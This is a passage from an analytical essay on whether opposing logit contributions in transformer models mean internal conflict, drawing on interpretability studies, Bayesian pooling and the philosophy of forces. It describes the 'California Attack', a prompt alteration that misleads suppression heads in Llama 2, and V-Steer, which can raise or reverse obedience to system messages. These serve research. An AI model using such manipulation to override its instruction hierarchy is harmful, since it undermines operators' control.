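The 35 suppressing heads vary widely in how much they attend to the forbidden word. The top ten give it about 20% of their attention on average, against 0.9% for the rest. The highest-ranked, L18H9, gives it 57%, while L31H27 gives it 0.04%. One head outside the group attends to the word more than L31H27 does and more strongly suppresses what it reads. Wang and colleagues could not fully explain why any single head attends where it does.

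These heads respond to more than the instruction. The strongest ones attend to the forbidden word most when it is the right answer, less when it is a related wrong answer, and least when it is unrelated. These heads therefore fall between the invented head, which responds only to the instruction, and L10H7, which depends on what earlier layers predict.

They also suppress the top answers without supplying one of their own, so the next answer on the list takes first place. If the model's ranking with a harmless forbidden word is "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT", "Tennis", then forbidding "Football" reliably produces "Tennis", the next answer that neither means the same as the forbidden word nor looks like it.

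I would give the most weight to an unintended behavior of these heads that Wang and colleagues call the California Attack. With "floor" as the forbidden word, Llama 2 completes the Golden Gate sentence with "California" 96.3% of the time. Adding two words to the start of the prompt, so that it describes "an obedient assistant from California", lowered that probability to 17.7% and made "San Francisco" the top answer. Replacing the output of the top suppressing head with its output from the unaltered prompt raised the probability of "California" to 37.3%. Doing the same for the top three heads raised it to 59.9%, and also replacing the outputs of four MLP layers raised it to 94.3%.

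The altered prompt makes no conflicting demands, since the model could name the right state without saying "floor". Yet the suppressing components strongly lower the right answer's logit, because that answer happens to appear near an instruction about forbidden words. Strongly opposed contributions are therefore poor evidence that the model faces a conflict. A similar attack worked on the 13-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues found no such attack for the largest version, but they had not analysed its heads in the same detail.

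### Opposite signs as a test for conflict

The California Attack casts doubt on the inference made in *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025). The study gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of incompatible constraints, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five. In some prompts, the system message held one constraint and the user's message held the other. In others, the user's message held both, one of them with a social cue, such as a claim that over 90% of professionals do it this way.

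For each prompt, Zeng took the model's next token and summed all the heads' contributions to its logit from the words of each constraint, giving totals $C_A$ and $C_B$. Zeng counted the model as detecting a conflict when one total was positive and the other negative. This happened in 25.61% of the system–user prompts and 16.42% of the prompts with a consensus cue.

The count can be too high or too low. Suppose the system message asks for English, the user asks for French, and the model is about to write "Je". The numbers below are invented contributions to the logits of "Je" and of "I", the likely start of an English answer.

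| | Votes on "Je" | Votes on "I" | Favours | Conflict by sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: system message | +0.5 | +2 | "I" by 1.5 | |
| Case 1: user's message | +3 | 0 | "Je" by 3 | No |
| Case 2: system message | −0.5 | −2 | "Je" by 1.5 | |
| Case 2: user's message | +3 | 0 | "Je" by 3 | Yes |

In case 1, the two messages have opposite effects on the choice between French and English, but the test detects no conflict because both raise "Je". In case 2, both messages raise "Je" relative to "I", yet the test detects a conflict. The sign of a vote on a single token depends on an arbitrary constant, so adding 1 to all the system message's votes in case 2 would make the apparent conflict disappear. Centring the votes would remove this dependence, but it would compare "Je" with tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all irrelevant to the choice of language.

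The choice of token is another problem. Zeng's prompts cover five kinds of constraint: language, number of words, number of sentences, using or avoiding a keyword, and how often to use it. The first word of an answer usually reveals the language, but an answer that begins with "The" could go on to have three sentences or twelve, so opposite signs on "The" are very weak evidence of a conflict over length.

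The percentages also lack a baseline. Two compatible instructions, or two irrelevant sentences, would sometimes get opposite signs too. If each constraint's total independently had a 15% chance of being negative, the signs would differ in 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 26%, of prompts. A 9% chance would give about 16%. These are roughly Zeng's two figures, so a difference in how often the totals are negative could produce them without the model detecting any conflict. Running the same test on compatible instructions would show how much of each percentage to discount.

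Zeng also reports which constraint wins, using the share $S_A = C_A/(C_A + C_B)$. When the denominator is negative, the shares reverse. If $C_A$ is −3 and $C_B$ is +1, $S_A$ is 1.5 and $S_B$ is −0.5, so the constraint that lowered the chosen token's logit counts as the winner. This can happen because the model may have chosen the token due to MLP layers or other parts of the prompt. For the consensus prompts, Zeng reports that the favoured constraint wins in 71.74% of all prompts. That is impossible when only 16.42% have opposite signs, so the figure is presumably a share of those 16.42%.

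These results leave open whether the model detects the conflict. Zeng's probes, trained on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, predicted well which constraint the answer would follow, as did Balp-Straffon and colleagues' probe. But predicting the outcome is different from detecting a conflict, and the sign count doesn't reliably measure either.

Zeng tried to make a model follow system messages more closely by adding a vector to its internal state on new system–user prompts. The vector was the model's average internal state on consensus prompts minus its average on system–user prompts. When the system message required the word "like" at least ten times and the user required it fewer than two times, the altered model used it 20 times. When the two swapped demands, the model produced near-gibberish containing the word more than 300 times. The vector increased the use of "like"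 regardless of who had asked for it. These are single examples, and in a test on answer length a random vector of the same size also had some effect.

### Reweighting the two instructions

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng et al.) presents V-Steer, which strengthens what a head reads from the system message and weakens what it reads from the user's conflicting words. It does this in heads where the user's words contribute more to the logits than the system message does. V-Steer does not change the attention weights, so strengthening one message within a head does not reduce what the head reads from the rest of the prompt.

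In two sizes of Llama 3.1 and one Qwen model, obedience to the system message rose from 4–18% to 70–92%. Adding "You must always follow this constraint." to the system message raised it only to 9–32%. The method could also reduce obedience. When prompts marked one request as higher status, for example by attributing it to a CEO and the other to an intern, boosting the low-status request cut obedience to the high-status one from 31–61% to 8–23%.

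What the model stores at the words of each instruction affects which instruction it follows. V-Steer can support this causal claim because it is an intervention, while vote-counting can't. A model that obeys the system message 5% of the time obeys it 92% of the time when V-Steer gives more weight to the stored information about that message, so the model's ordinary failures don't come from losing the instruction when it reads it.

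It is less clear what the results show about the heads. V-Steer strengthens one instruction while weakening the other. Weakening the user's instruction far enough amounts to deleting it, so nothing is left to conflict with the system message. The model would then be expected to obey the system message whichever heads were edited. The claim that the votes identify the right heads needs a comparison with the same edit in randomly chosen heads, like the control that Pandere and colleagues ran. The edits also change what later layers receive, so their success doesn't show that the direct votes measured influence accurately.

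V-Steer's success doesn't support Zeng's conflict count either, because V-Steer's selection rule compares the sizes of the two parts of a vote and doesn't require them to have opposite signs.

### Which of the four conditions the cases meet

| Parties | Separate parties | Own answer alone | Opposed in a quantity that matters | Hindrance, trace or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and relation heads (Pythia-2.8b) | Yes | Rarely | On some pairs of tokens | No sign of it |
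| Recall and copying (GPT-2 small) | Doubtful when the subject contains the answer | Yes | Yes, the fact's lead over the copied word | Not measured |
| Memory and context heads (3–4 billion parameters) | Partly | Unclear | Yes, shown by ablation | Not measured |
| Recall and suppression (Llama 2) | Yes | Recall only | Yes, the forbidden word's lead | Yes, in the California Attack |
| System and user instructions (Llama 3.1 8B) | In the text, but they share heads | Each instruction does | Probably, from V-Steer | Not measured |

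The memory and context heads are marked only "partly" in the first column because earlier research, which Pandere and colleagues build on, found that the most influential heads often do both jobs. Pandere and colleagues score each head from −1 (pure memory) to +1 (pure context) and split this continuous range into two groups.

Llama 2 meets the fourth condition because suppression can do harm that no instruction requires. In the California Attack, the suppressing components stop the model from giving a correct answer that it would otherwise give 96% of the time. This is the case closest to harmful competition, but the suppressing components fail the second condition because they don't promote an answer of their own.

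Recall and copying in GPT-2 small come closest to being rival processes. For them to compete, the false sentence would have to weaken the recall of "Apple", not just add votes for "Google". One could test this by replacing the false sentence with a neutral one of the same length. If the components that recall "Apple" contribute less to its logit with the false sentence than with the neutral one, copying hinders recall. If they contribute the same, the votes just add up. The models are open and the votes take little compute to measure, but the experiments above compare the two words within a prompt and don't compare prompts with and without the false sentence.

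Attention weights give one hint of hindrance. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* plots one failure layer by layer. When the model is about to begin a French answer, it attends mostly to the user's conflicting words, especially in the later layers. The weight a head gives those words can't also go to the system message. Showing that the user's words drew weight away from the system message would require running the model with the same system message but without the conflicting request, to see whether the weight returns.

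## Summed logits as pooled evidence or as a compromise between sub-agents

Suppose the false sentence about Google left GPT-2 small's recall of "Apple" intact, so that the two sets of contributions to the logits added up. The sum could be read as a running total of evidence about the next token, with each contribution as one piece of evidence. It could also be read as a compromise between small agents, with each contribution as one agent's opinion. Both readings fit any model that ends in a plain sum and a softmax, so measuring the contributions can't decide between them.

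### Adding up evidence

Bayes' rule says how to revise a probability on receiving news, and it is simplest when stated in odds. Suppose you would have received the news with probability $a$ if the event is going to happen and with probability $b$ if it isn't. Then the event's odds are multiplied by $a/b$, the Bayes factor. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes an addition:

$$\log(\text{new odds}) = \log(\text{old odds}) + \log\frac{a}{b}$$

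A second piece of news adds its own log Bayes factor if the two pieces are conditionally independent, meaning that once you know whether the event happens, hearing one tells you nothing about the other.

In the Golden Gate example, the log-odds of "California" are −1.3 without the two heads. The recalling head raises them to 2.7, and the suppressing head lowers them to −2.3. These changes equal the heads' logit contributions, +4 and −5, because each head affects only the logit for "California". Wang and colleagues prove the general rule that adding $c$ to one token's logit, with the others fixed, adds $c$ to that token's log-odds. In Bayesian terms, the recalling head's contribution corresponds to evidence that is 55 times as likely if "California" comes next as if it doesn't.

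Wang and colleagues score the components of Llama 2 in this unit. They write that if we imagine the model as a Bayesian that aggregates information from its components, a component's score in their patching experiment is an average log Bayes factor. They prefer this unit because probabilities hide large effects near 0 and 1. Raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% adds less than one percentage point, but the token's logit has to rise by 9.22.

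### Does conflicting evidence put the judge in conflict?

A judge hears one witness place the defendant at the scene and another place him across town. She can weigh both reports and settle on a 60% probability that he was there without feeling torn. If contributions to a transformer's logit are like these reports, then +4 and −5 compete only in the sense that they have opposite signs, since the −5 outweighs the +4 without weakening it.

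The evidence reading covers only the final sum. One component can still change what a later component writes, and the evidence reading has no bearing on whether that happened. Similarly, a judge could calmly weigh the first witness's testimony even if someone had threatened that witness before the trial.

The evidence reading also requires that the evidence be about which word comes next. An instruction not to say "California" is excellent evidence about that, since people who have agreed not to say a word seldom say it. But the instruction is irrelevant to which state the bridge is in, so a vote of −5 based on it would be a mistake if that were the question.

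Reading the summed logits as pooled evidence removes one conflict but leaves another. A witness who has promised both to tell the truth and to keep a secret faces conflicting demands. Someone predicting what the witness will say does not, and the evidence reading puts the model in that position. But the user of a chat model wants an answer from it, and the two requirements in the prompt are still incompatible.

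The evidence reading also changes how we interpret Camassa and Shiller's "EU" experiment. Each contrary turn is evidence that this speaker answers "EU", and the user's instruction is evidence for "USA". On this reading, a model that ends up answering "EU" is not weak-willed. It may still be wrong, because the user meant the instruction to settle the matter whatever the earlier answers were, so those answers should not have counted as evidence. The dispute is then about what should count as evidence, which can't be settled by adding up the logits.

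Reading the summed logits as pooled evidence removes competition between the components at the final sum, but moves the rest of the problem to the prompt and the choice of question. This reading is also less natural after instruction training. When a model learns from ordinary text, there is a fact about which token came next, and the components' contributions can be evidence about it, but when the model later learns from people's ratings of its answers, there is no existing text for the contributions to be evidence about.

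### Evidence counted twice

Adding log Bayes factors is correct only for independent evidence, but a transformer adds contributions to its logits whether or not they are independent. The simple spam filter has the same weakness. Its weight of +3 for "prize" means that the word is about 20 times as common in spam as in ordinary mail. Suppose "winner" also has a weight of +3 but appears only in messages that contain "prize". Seeing "winner" then adds no information, yet the filter's total rises from 3 to 6, and its confidence from 95% to 99.8%.

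A sum can still be right for overlapping evidence if its terms allow for the overlap. For two pieces of news, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two possible tokens, $a$ and $b$:

$$\log\frac{P(x_1,x_2\mid a)}{P(x_1,x_2\mid b)}=\log\frac{P(x_1\mid a)}{P(x_1\mid b)}+\log\frac{P(x_2\mid a,x_1)}{P(x_2\mid b,x_1)}$$

The last term is what the second piece adds once the first is known, which for "winner" is zero. Training adjusts all of a transformer's components together so that the total predicts well, and this could produce such terms. But a component's vote would then be a correction that makes sense only alongside the other votes, rather than the evidence the component carries by itself, so removing the component would not be like removing one witness.

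Copy suppression could be a correction of this sort. If several heads all copy "love" from the same earlier word, the summed logits count one piece of evidence several times, and the model gives "love" too high a probability. A later head that subtracts some of the excess would improve the total. McDougall and colleagues' finding that L10H7 reduces overconfidence fits this explanation, although they didn't test this explanation.

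Wang and colleagues tested whether their components behave independently. The joint effect of their top components is larger than the sum of the separate effects, but the two are close when there are few components, and closer in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models than in the smallest one. They conclude that the Bayesian interpretation "is not too far off from the truth".

This test cannot detect double counting, though. If two heads read the same word and contributed the same evidence, their contributions would still add almost perfectly. Checking whether the heads' information overlaps would require comparing what they write across many prompts.

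There is some evidence that models discount repetition. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered in character, for instance as a psychopath or a narcissist. The model then had to say yes or no to a new statement, such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want." They also steered the model towards the character by adding a vector to its activations.

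Their formula treats steering as a change in the prior odds and the examples as evidence. Independent, equally informative examples would raise the log-odds in proportion to their number, $N$. In the formula, the log-odds instead rise in proportion to $N^{1-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ fitted to the data, so each new example counts for less than the one before. For example, if the log-odds started at −6 and rose by $\sqrt{N}$, the model would reach even odds after 36 examples, or after 16 with a steering vector that added 2 to the log-odds. At 25 examples, the vector would raise the probability from 27% to 73%.

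For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over five characters. This strongly supports the claim that examples and steering add in log-odds. It gives weaker support for describing the process as Bayesian, because the formula is an S-shaped curve applied to a sum and could be fitted without interpreting it in terms of belief. Examples and steering are also both interventions by the experimenters, so the result doesn't show that the contributions of individual heads are pieces of evidence.

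*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) looks more directly at the heads, in small transformers trained on sequences from a random process. The researchers know the rules of the process, so they can calculate what an ideal Bayesian would believe at each point. An ideal Bayesian revises its belief one observation at a time, whereas attention reads all earlier positions at once. The trained models compromise by summing the outputs of specialised heads, which approximates the step-by-step revision. Addition can therefore approximate Bayesian updating fairly well even where it isn't the exact rule, at least when the process is simple enough for researchers to know its rules.

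### Multiplying opinions and averaging them

In the second reading, softmax first turns each component's votes into probabilities. The recalling head's votes, (4, 0, 0), become a distribution that gives "California" 96%. Because adding logits multiplies probabilities, the model's output is the product of all the components' distributions, rescaled to add up to one. A model built this way is called a product of experts, and Geoffrey Hinton published a method for training such models in 2002.

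| | California | Nevada | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling head's "opinion" | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| Suppressing head's "opinion" | 0.3% | 50% | 50% |
| Everything else | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Multiplied and rescaled (the model) | 9% | 67% | 24% |
| Averaged | 39% | 36% | 24% |

The last row shows the result of picking one of the three opinions at random and using it alone to choose the word. "California" would be the most common answer, although the prompt forbids it. For a single token, every component's contribution counts every time, so it is wrong to picture one component or another in charge on each occasion, as talk of a habit "winning this time" suggests.

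Statisticians who study how to merge several experts' forecasts have long compared these two rules. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, apply them to the inside of a network. For members with distributions $P_i$ and weights $\beta_i$ that are never negative and add up to one, the linear pool and the logarithmic pool are

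$$P_{\text{lin}}(o)=\sum_i \beta_i P_i(o),\qquad P_{\text{log}}(o)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

Here $o$ is an outcome, such as a token, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Unlike the linear pool, the logarithmic pool lets any member with a positive weight veto an outcome by giving it probability zero, since that makes the whole product zero.

The logarithmic and linear pools are both best compromises in the sense that they minimise a weighted total of the members' Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one distribution is from another, but they take the divergence in opposite directions. The logarithmic pool keeps the group from giving much probability to anything a member considers nearly impossible, while the linear pool keeps it from neglecting anything a member takes seriously.

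The logarithmic pool takes a weighted average of its members' log-probabilities, whereas a transformer adds votes in full. If two members each give an answer 90%, equal-weight pooling still gives it 90%. But two independent pieces of evidence that would each justify 90%, starting from even odds, together justify nearly 99%. A plain transformer's sum works like the combined evidence. We can always rewrite that sum as a pool by first making each member's opinion more extreme, and this freedom causes a problem discussed later.

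### When can every member gain?

Lee and colleagues define an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. They borrow from active inference, a theory in neuroscience, the idea that an agent's predictions are also its aims, so a hungry agent gives high probability to getting food. An agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. Lee and colleagues choose this measure because training rewards language models for the log-probability they give to real text.

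An agent benefits from joining a group if its expected welfare is higher when outcomes follow the group's distribution $P$ than when they follow its own:

$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}_P[\log P_i]-\mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i]$$

They prove that with only two possible outcomes, no choice of pooling weights lets one of two disagreeing agents gain without the other losing. With three or more outcomes, some groups can pool so that every member gains. This never happens under linear pooling, because a mixture is more uncertain than its members are on average, which lowers their average score.

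Equal weights show both cases:

| Member A | Member B | Logarithmic pool | A's score, alone → pooled | B's score, alone → pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.4) | −0.325 → −0.984 | −0.500 → −1.055 |
| (0.07, 0.03, 0.90) | (0.03, 0.07, 0.90) | (0.046, 0.046, 0.908) | −0.386 → −0.381 | −0.386 → −0.381 |

In the first row, the square roots of the products for the two outcomes are √(0.9 × 0.2) = 0.424 and √(0.1 × 0.8) = 0.283. Dividing each by their total gives 0.6 and 0.4. Member A's score is then 0.6 × log 0.9 + 0.4 × log 0.1 = −0.984, compared with −0.325 alone.

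The two-outcome result follows from a short formula. If member $i$ gives the first outcome probability $x_i$ and the pool gives it $x$, then

$$\Delta_i=(x-x_i)\log\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}$$

A member gains only if the pool gives the outcome that member favours a higher probability than the member does. But the pool always lies between the two members, so the more extreme member must lose. When the members favour different outcomes, as in the table, both lose. When they favour the same outcome, for example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, the pool is 0.79, so the more moderate member gains 0.08 and the more extreme one loses 0.25.

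In the three-outcome case, the members agree on the third outcome and disagree only about the two unlikely ones. Each member assigns 7% to an outcome to which the other assigns 3%, so pooling lowers the total probability of the disputed outcomes and raises that of the shared favourite. Lee and colleagues prove their general result with groups of this shape.

The formula also shows that this notion of welfare is odd. Member A gives the first outcome 90%, but its score would be highest if the group gave that outcome 100%. An agent whose aim was the distribution (0.9, 0.1) should prefer that the group adopt exactly that distribution. On this definition, a member benefits from a group roughly when its favourite outcome becomes more certain.

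### Can the mathematics find sub-agents?

Any sum can be described as a pool, including the one in the spam filter, where the words clearly have no interests. With equal weights, "prize" becomes an agent that is 99.8% sure the message is spam, and "meeting" becomes an agent that is 98% sure it isn't. Pooling them gives the filter's 73% probability of spam, and Lee and colleagues' theorem implies that pooling makes both agents worse off.

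Lee and colleagues' own theorems strengthen the objection. They prove that any distribution $P$ that gives every outcome some probability is the logarithmic pool of as many different agents as we like, with whatever weights we choose (as long as at least two are positive). For two agents with equal weights, we can pick any second agent $Q$ and set the first to be proportional to $P^2/Q$. The distribution (0.6, 0.4) is the pool of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), but also of (0.69, 0.31) and (0.5, 0.5), and of (0.996, 0.004) and (0.01, 0.99). The output alone therefore can't tell us whether the agents disagreed strongly or only slightly.

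Who benefits also depends on how we divide the model into sub-agents, not on the model alone. We can provably split one member of a group in which everyone gains so that one of the new, smaller members loses, without changing the group's distribution.

The weights have the same effect in the Golden Gate example. If the opinion of the row "everything else" is the softmax of its votes, as in the table of opinions, its expected score rises from −0.98 alone to −0.89 under the model's output, so it gains from the group. If we follow the definition strictly and give the three rows weights of one third, we have to triple the votes before applying softmax, and the row's score falls from −0.37 to −1.10. Whether the row gains or loses therefore depends on the convention, even though the votes and the model are the same.

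The best reply is that Lee and colleagues claim only that if a model contains components that are agents in their sense, the theorems apply to those components. They do not offer the theorems as a way to discover agents. They write that their decompositions need not correspond to any circuit or persona inside a trained model, and that words like "persona" are heuristic names.

The theorems still have content under this condition, because Lee and colleagues prove that, for any number of members, there are sets of opinions that no choice of positive weights can pool to everyone's benefit. So if researchers had identified the parties on other grounds and had some reason to fix the weights, they could use the theorems to learn whether the parties could all do better together, which they hadn't already assumed.

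The "Waluigi effect", named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games, is the informal observation that training a model into a helpful character can make the opposite character easier to bring out. Assuming the sub-agents exist, Lee and colleagues prove that if the helpful agent's weight rises while the group's distribution hardly changes, the weight of some opposed agent must also rise, unless the weights of agents similar to the helpful one fall. In terms of votes, this is arithmetic, since a new push of +2 leaves the total unchanged only if something else supplies −2. The opposition follows from the assumption that the output hardly changes, but training usually aims to change the output.

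*Notes on Compositional Agency*, a set of undated personal notes, reports a criterion that Ngo suggested in conversation. A part is a sub-agent only if it has situational awareness, meaning that it responds to its place in the wider world in ways that advance its purposes. The report is second-hand, but the criterion is the right kind, because an arbitrary division of a sum won't meet it.

The suppressing heads in Llama 2 don't seem to meet it either. In the California Attack, they push down a correct answer because it happens to appear in the prompt, which would be odd if their purpose were to enforce the instruction. A larger process, such as a character that the model can play over many tokens, is a better candidate. To test one, researchers would need to show that it pursues the same end by different means as circumstances change, which they can't do with a table of votes for one token.

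## Opposed forces in physics compared with opposed logit contributions

Forces add as vectors, as logit contributions do, and people don't think of a force as evidence or a small agent. Forces are therefore a plainer comparison for summed logits.

Suppose two ropes pull a stationary 10-kilogram block on smooth ice in opposite directions, each with a force of 100 newtons. Physicists call the two pulls component forces (unrelated to the components of a model) and their sum the resultant, which here is zero. Under Newton's second law, the block's acceleration equals the resultant divided by its mass, so the block stays still. If the right-hand pull grows to 120 newtons, the resultant is 20 newtons to the right, and the block accelerates at 2 metres per second squared.

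Contributions of +5 and −5 to a logit difference cancel, as do the pulls of two ropes dragging a block equally hard in opposite directions. Before asking whether the ropes compete, we need to know how many forces act on the block, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Do component forces exist?

In her 1980 essay *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, Cartwright wrote that "Nature does not 'add' forces". Her example is a pair of bodies with both mass and electric charge. The law of gravity gives the size of the gravitational force between them, and Coulomb's law gives the size of the electric force. Cartwright held that only the resultant force occurs, and that the component forces are numbers people use to calculate it.

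Cartwright was arguing against John Stuart Mill, who thought that when causes combine in this way, none defeats another and each has its full effect. On his view, a body that one force pushes north and another pushes east travels as far in each direction as each force alone would have carried it. She replied that a body pulled equally from both sides doesn't move, yet Mill would have to say that it has moved several feet to the left and several feet to the right. She suggested that the laws might instead describe powers. Two bodies have the power to produce a gravitational force of a certain size, but what they produce depends on which other powers are at work.

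Lewis Creary answered in 1981 that the component forces are real and the resultant is a mathematical fiction. Laws like that of gravity specify which forces act on a body, and a separate law specifies what those forces do together. Wilson (2009) points out in *The Causal Argument Against Component Forces* that Cartwright later conceded Creary might be right about forces. Cartwright still objected that few subjects have a general rule of combination like vector addition. For example, engineers have one law for how a substance spreads when its concentration is uneven, but they need a special correction when the temperature is also uneven.

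Balanced forces are awkward for anyone who denies that component forces exist. In *Cartwright on laws and composition*, Spurrett (2001) imagines a body that hangs motionless because an electric force pushes it up as strongly as gravity pulls it down. Without these two forces, it is hard to explain why the body stays where it is, or why it would fall if it lost some of its charge. Wilson replies that a zero force is still a force, and that Newton's law explains why it produces no motion.

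Wilson rejects component forces for a different reason. The resultant alone is enough to produce a body's acceleration, and so are the component forces acting together. If the resultant is distinct from the component forces, every such acceleration has two complete causes, which philosophers call overdetermination, so one or the other must be rejected. Wilson keeps the resultant because Newton's second law refers to a single force, and because we seem to feel a single force, as when a rider on a spinning fairground ride feels one push against the wall.

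There are also cases where we seem to feel component forces. When two evenly matched arm wrestlers begin to push, the resultant force on each hand is zero, as it was before they started, but now they feel pressure. Wilson grants that component forces could explain the change, but argues that something else could too, such as the potential energy that depends on the positions of the parts of their hands.

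Rowbottom, in *On Component Forces in Physics*, accepts that the component forces and the resultant can't both exist, but he thinks the component forces are the ones that do. He argues that people had a notion of component forces before Newton, from studying weights on levers and tension in strings, and that we can measure them with springs. In his example, two compressed springs push on a cylinder at right angles to each other, and a third spring, at 45 degrees to both, holds it still. He counts three forces, one for each deformed spring.

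He also doubts that feelings can settle how many forces there are. A boxing glove driven by one strong spring can punch exactly like a glove driven by two weaker springs side by side. An observer can tell the gloves apart only by examining the mechanism or seeing what happens when a spring breaks.

In *The Composition of Forces*, Massin holds that component and resultant forces are both real because they overlap. Suppose an apple weighs 1 newton and the air resists its fall with 0.4 newtons. The air counteracts 0.4 newtons of the weight, and the remaining 0.6 newtons is the resultant. Massin compares resultant forces to the soldiers who survive a battle. Since the resultant is part of the weight, the two do not cause the fall twice over. When two opposite pulls balance, nothing remains, so there is no resultant.

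This account has more difficulty with forces that meet at an angle. If two horses on opposite banks tow a barge, Massin splits each pull into a forward part and a part towards the horse's own bank. The sideways parts cancel and the forward parts add. But if one horse starts first, its pull has no sideways part until the other joins in, so a force's parts depend on which other forces are present. One of Massin's replies is that the barge breaks the original pulls into new forces, which he admits has a drawback.

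| | Component forces real? | Resultant real? | Forces on the balanced block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartwright | No | Yes | None, on Spurrett's reading |
| Wilson | No | Yes | One, of size zero |
| Creary and Rowbottom | Yes | No | Two |
| Massin | Yes | Yes, as what is left of the component forces | Two, with no resultant |

All five would predict the same motion for the block. As Rowbottom remarks, physics succeeds without agreement on what the forces in its equations refer to. The dispute is still useful here because its arguments depend on features that transformers may or may not share with blocks and ropes.

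### Where a transformer does its adding

The attention heads in a transformer layer together produce a list of numbers, which the computer stores in memory and then adds to the residual stream. It does the same with the output of each MLP layer. Researchers can print the numbers before and after each addition, so Cartwright's doubt about whether component forces exist does not apply to the outputs of whole layers.

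Overdetermination isn't a problem either. The layers' outputs cause the sum, and the sum causes the logits, so each logit has one chain of causes. Wilson rejects a chain like this for forces. She reasons that a component force acting alone moves a body directly, so it shouldn't need to act through a resultant when other forces are present. But a transformer layer never acts on the logits directly. Even if every other layer wrote zeros, its output could reach the unembedding matrix only through the residual stream.

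We also know why the outputs add, whereas for forces this was long disputed. If two arrows from the same point represent two forces, the resultant is the diagonal of the parallelogram they form. Lange's *A Tale of Two Vectors* recounts a nineteenth-century dispute over whether this rule follows from Newton's second law or is independent of it. Daniel Bernoulli thought it was independent, and that forces would combine in the same way even if force were proportional to, say, the square of acceleration.

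Adding the outputs of a transformer's components is a design choice, and Kimi K3's designers chose a different rule. If engineers replaced softmax, the final step, with another function, the outputs would still add up to the same stream, but a contribution of +4 to a token's logit would no longer multiply its odds by 55.

Inside a single layer, matters are closer to Cartwright's description. In Llama 2 7B, each of a layer's 32 heads ends its work with 128 numbers. The program places these end to end, which gives a list of 4,096 numbers, and multiplies the whole list by one matrix:

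$$W_O\begin{pmatrix}h_1\\ \vdots\\ h_{32}\end{pmatrix}=W_O^{(1)}h_1+\dots+W_O^{(32)}h_{32}$$

Here $h_k$ is the list of 128 numbers from head $k$, and $W_O^{(k)}$ is the block of 128 columns in $W_O$ that multiplies it. The right-hand side has a separate vector for each head, which attribution tables use. The two sides are equal by algebra, but programs usually compute only the left-hand side, which doesn't require computing the separate vectors.

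Suppose the recalling head supplies the number 2, which the matrix multiplies by 2, and the suppressing head supplies 1, which the matrix multiplies by −5. The total is 4 − 5 = −1. Many processors multiply and add in one operation, so they can go straight from 4 to −1 without storing −5.

The votes aren't part of the computation either. A transformer multiplies the final residual stream by the unembedding matrix without ever computing any one head's effect on the logit for "California", which researchers work out afterwards. What Cartwright wrote about forces is therefore nearly true of votes, since people add votes when they do calculations, while the model adds vectors, often several at once.

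The heads' contributions can be real even if their sum doesn't contain them as separate parts. Spurrett compares demanding that a sum contain its parts to a bank customer's demand for the very notes she deposited. Researchers' software can compute each head's vector separately without changing the model's predictions, except for tiny rounding differences. Whether heads compete therefore shouldn't depend on whether their vectors are stored separately; otherwise, switching to that software would create the competition.

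Whichever program runs, each head has its own 128 numbers, and researchers can change them without changing those of any other head in the layer. The two springs behind the boxing glove are separate in this sense, since one can break while the other holds.

### Are heads like the sources of forces?

Forces come from bodies. The earth exerts the apple's weight and the air exerts the drag, and these forces follow different laws. Creary, as Rowbottom quotes him, used this to distinguish natural component forces, which have real physical causes, from merely mathematical ones, which arise when someone resolves a force into parts. For example, the weight of a car parked on a hill is a natural force, but its downhill component is merely mathematical.

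A similar distinction applies to logit contributions. Splitting a head's output with an arbitrary vector is as artificial as dividing the car's weight, but splitting a layer into its heads is more natural because each head computes its output separately.

Heads in the same layer also act independently of each other, as gravity and electric forces do. The earth pulls on a charged body just as hard whether or not an electric force opposes the pull, and what a head writes doesn't depend on what the other heads in its layer write.

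Heads in later layers often lack this independence, but so do some forces. A table pushes up on a book as hard as the book presses down, and the push disappears when someone lifts the book. Massin's example of balanced forces, an apple hanging from a flexible branch, is similar, because the branch bends until its pull matches the apple's weight. The copy-suppressing head L10H7 resembles the branch because its push partly depends on the heads it counteracts, while the invented suppressing head resembles gravity because its −5 doesn't depend on what it counteracts. Forces can be equal and opposite in either case, so a list of forces doesn't show whether one is a response to the other.

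One could also treat the words of the prompt as the sources. A trained head's weights are fixed, like a law, and the text supplies what the head acts on. The forbidden word would push "California" down through one head, and the words about the bridge would push it up through another. This matches how people talk about instructions, but words are much less independent than bodies. A second planet wouldn't weaken the earth's pull on an apple, whereas an extra sentence in a prompt takes attention from the other words in any head that attends to it.

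Heads are therefore the better candidates for sources in the physicist's sense, though only the heads of a single layer come close. A head's output also has no simple formula like the one for gravity, which needs only two masses and a distance. The output depends on the whole text so far, as earlier layers have processed it.

### Who is responsible for the result

Sources matter partly because people want to know what produced an outcome. Massin imagines Tybalt pushing Romeo towards a cliff with 20 newtons while Juliet pulls him back with 10. The resultant force is 10 newtons towards the cliff. If each person's share of responsibility were their force divided by the resultant, Tybalt's share would be 200% and Juliet's −100%.

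Massin thinks that a share can't be negative or greater than one, so he cancels the opposed parts first. This leaves 10 newtons of Tybalt's push, so Tybalt is fully responsible for the acceleration and Juliet isn't responsible at all. She made a difference to it, since Romeo would have accelerated faster without her, but she didn't contribute to it.

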